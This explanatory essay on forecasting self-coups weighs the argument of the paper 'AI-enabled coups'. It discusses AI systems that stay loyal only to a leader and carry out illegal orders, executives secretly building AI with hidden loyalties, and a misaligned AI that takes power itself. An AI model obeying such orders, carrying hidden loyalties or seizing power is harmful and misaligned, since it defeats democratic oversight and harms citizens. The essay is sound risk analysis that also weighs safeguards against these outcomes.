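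In a democracy, such purchases probably indicate recent protest more than a coming power grab. They may still affect whether an attempt succeeds. The crowds outside South Korea's Assembly helped lawmakers get in and vote, and a government that could identify and detain organisers beforehand might have faced a smaller crowd.

### The argument that AI will help leaders seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, made the case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Despite the title, the paper also covers seizures by leaders already in office. Its argument concerns AI that is more capable than people at most tasks, and has four steps.

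Leaders have needed many people to guard the parliament, arrest the opposition, run the ministries and pay the army. If enough of them refuse, an illegal order has no effect.

One objection is that leaders need only a few commanders, since everybody else is used to obeying. Tunisia, where the army obeyed at once, supports this. South Korea supports Davidson and his colleagues, because Yoon had his top commanders with him and the soldiers and police who stayed passive were lower-ranking. In Peru the refusal came from the top. The need for cooperation therefore limits leaders only in some cases, and a forecaster should expect AI to matter most in countries where soldiers and officials would have refused.

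**AI could replace much of the cooperation leaders need to seize power.** Davidson and his colleagues expect that leaders could eventually use AI systems loyal only to them in place of soldiers and officials. A system built to obey its owner would carry out an order to close parliament even when a human officer might have doubts.

Software can now do much of the work of surveillance with a far smaller staff than it once required. According to Frantz and colleagues, the East German secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, a rate that would require about 150,000 spies in a country of ten million people. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* summarises a study by the political scientist Xu Xu, who found that digital surveillance also leads to more targeted repression and so lowers the cost of buying people's support.

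The strongest evidence against the idea that digital tools replace human enforcers also comes from Frantz and colleagues, who found that when dictatorships increased their digital repression, torture and political killings by the state increased too. Software found the targets, but people still had to arrest, interrogate and imprison them, so the regimes relied on human enforcers at least as much as before. China's police forces also fit this pattern, since they still hired desk officers.

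Davidson and his colleagues can fairly reply that this evidence concerns tools such as camera networks, which replace lookouts, while they are describing machines that could do every job, including the use of force. But that means past data can neither confirm nor refute this step in their argument. Partial replacement is more relevant for the next few years. If software lets a leader do with 500 loyal officers what used to take 5,000, he can choose the 500 most loyal and do without those whose loyalty he doubts.

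AI can replace labour more easily than it can replace votes. No AI system could have cast the parliamentary votes that passed Fidesz's new constitution. The argument about AI replacing labour therefore applies more directly to self-coups than to executive aggrandizement, at least while a leader still needs a legislature to pass his laws. AI could still help an aggrandizing leader monitor his opponents and run ministries after he has dismissed their staff.

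Leaders in office have the best access to these systems. They command the army and police, control budgets, and can use the law to make companies cooperate. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

But private companies build the most capable systems, so a company can refuse to cooperate, as a general can. Early in 2026 Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other government contractors, and Anthropic sued. This shows that a supplier can refuse, but also that a government can punish it and turn to other suppliers. However, the dispute was over contract terms in a democracy with working courts, and nobody was trying to seize power.

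The leader's rivals can also have access to AI. Davidson and his colleagues worry about military leaders, and about company executives who might secretly build AI systems loyal to themselves. If generals control the AI that runs the army's equipment, the main effect could be more coups rather than more self-coups. Whether AI adds more to the risk of coups or self-coups depends on who can give these systems orders, which will differ between countries.

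**Seizures from office therefore become more likely.** This follows if the first three steps hold and nothing else changes, but opponents will have AI too. Journalists could use it to search leaked documents, and courts and legislatures could use it to check what the executive is doing. The record of digital technology so far is mixed. Social media helped protesters overthrow four long-ruling Arab leaders around 2011, but within a few years other governments had learned to use it against protesters.

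A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users did not intend, he has made it easy for it to take power itself. This risk might deter a careful leader, but Yoon and Castillo both acted against poor odds, and there is little reason to expect other leaders to judge the reliability of AI better than those two judged the loyalty of their officers.

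Developers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Without these protections, every copy of a system would obey an illegal order. The protections might even make such orders harder to carry out than they are with human soldiers, who would be divided, because every copy would refuse.

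The first step has the best evidence, and the second is the most doubtful for the next few years. The third is true of ordinary government software but uncertain for the most advanced AI. For illustration, a forecaster who gave these steps probabilities of 90, 30 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all three at about 16 percent. The argument can deserve serious attention even if the outcome it describes is not the most likely one.

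### What a model trained on the past would miss

Soldiers who would refuse an order also deter some leaders from trying, and the datasets don't record the leaders who held back.

Suppose that, over five years, ten of 100 elected leaders would close parliament if they expected their officers to obey. Eight of them expect a refusal, so only two try. A model trained on this record would estimate the risk at 2 percent. If AI then lets four of the eight close parliament without those officers, six leaders will try. The model's inputs, the countries' incomes, courts and legislatures, have not changed, so it still forecasts 2 percent when the true risk is 6 percent.

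If the true rate were still two attempts in five years, six or more would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Seeing that many would be good evidence that the rate had risen, but the modeller would have that evidence only after the five years were over.

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait can combine the model's estimate with one that assumes the check has weakened. The result depends on how likely it is that the check has weakened.

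| Chance that the check has weakened | Combined five-year risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 6.0% |

At 10 percent, the adjustment is smaller than the variation between datasets in what counts as a self-coup. A forecaster looking two years ahead could reasonably ignore it. Over ten or twenty years, the check is more likely to weaken, and a forecast that ignores that possibility could be badly wrong.

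### Which predictors would still work

Some predictors work because they measure a leader's motives. Others work because they measure how other people will respond, and only these depend on human cooperation.

| Predictor | What it measures | If AI replaced much human cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile legislature, prosecutions, end of a final term | Motive | Should still work |
| Governing party's anti-pluralism | Willingness to break rules | Should still work |
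| Enough seats to change the constitution | The legal route | Should still work |
| Army's stance | Whether officers will obey | Would lose much of its value |
| President's popularity | Officers' willingness and the size of protests | Would lose some of its value |
| Strength of the courts | Limits that officials enforce | Would depend on who controls the systems |
| Income | Long-standing advantages of rich democracies | Could weaken or reverse |

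Income could distort a model's forecasts more than any other predictor, because it would fail in the countries forecasters consider safest. Models rate rich democracies as low-risk, but these countries are also likely to buy advanced AI first. If AI makes it easier for leaders to seize power, the danger would appear earliest in countries with few past seizures, where a model has the least data to learn from.

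Courts have no troops of their own, so they depend on police, officials and ministers to carry out their rulings. If a president's office gave instructions directly to AI systems that did this work, a court would need some way to make those systems follow a ruling against the president. V-Dem's score for the courts might stay high until the first time the president ignored a ruling.

Forecasters would need to revise the model of whether attempts succeed more than the model of whether leaders make them, because the outcomes in Tunisia and Peru differed mostly through people's decisions to obey or refuse. In the model of attempts, they would keep the predictors of motive but raise the baseline rate.

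### Signs that the check is weakening

A forecaster can look for the change directly, in records that many democracies publish.

- **Purchases.** Beraja and colleagues built their data from government procurement records. A researcher could do the same for democracies, noting which agency bought each system and whether it followed protests.
- **Staffing.** Fewer patrol officers and more desk staff after such a purchase would suggest that software is replacing people. A cut in the police budget would look similar, so the comparison should include forces that bought nothing.
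- **Control.** The important facts are whether one office can instruct the systems alone, and whether parliament, the courts or an inspector can see the instructions afterwards.
- **Suppliers.** A government may remove limits on use from its contracts, rely on a single supplier or punish one that refuses.
- **Refusals.** Officials sometimes resign or are dismissed for refusing an illegal order. If the work then goes ahead without replacements, their refusal no longer protects anything.

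Procurement records are the easiest of these signs to count but also the weakest, since police forces buy software for many ordinary reasons. Changes in control of military and intelligence systems are more informative but harder to see, because governments often keep the rules for those systems secret. Forecasters may have to rely on parliamentary inquiries and leaks to learn of such changes.

The forecaster should write down the list of signs in advance and apply it to every democracy, as with a leader's first hostile act. If most countries that show a given sign stay democratic for years, the sign is a poor one, and the forecaster should lower the probability that the check has weakened. If a president closes parliament even though his senior commanders have publicly refused to help, the forecaster should sharply raise that probability for every country that has bought similar systems.
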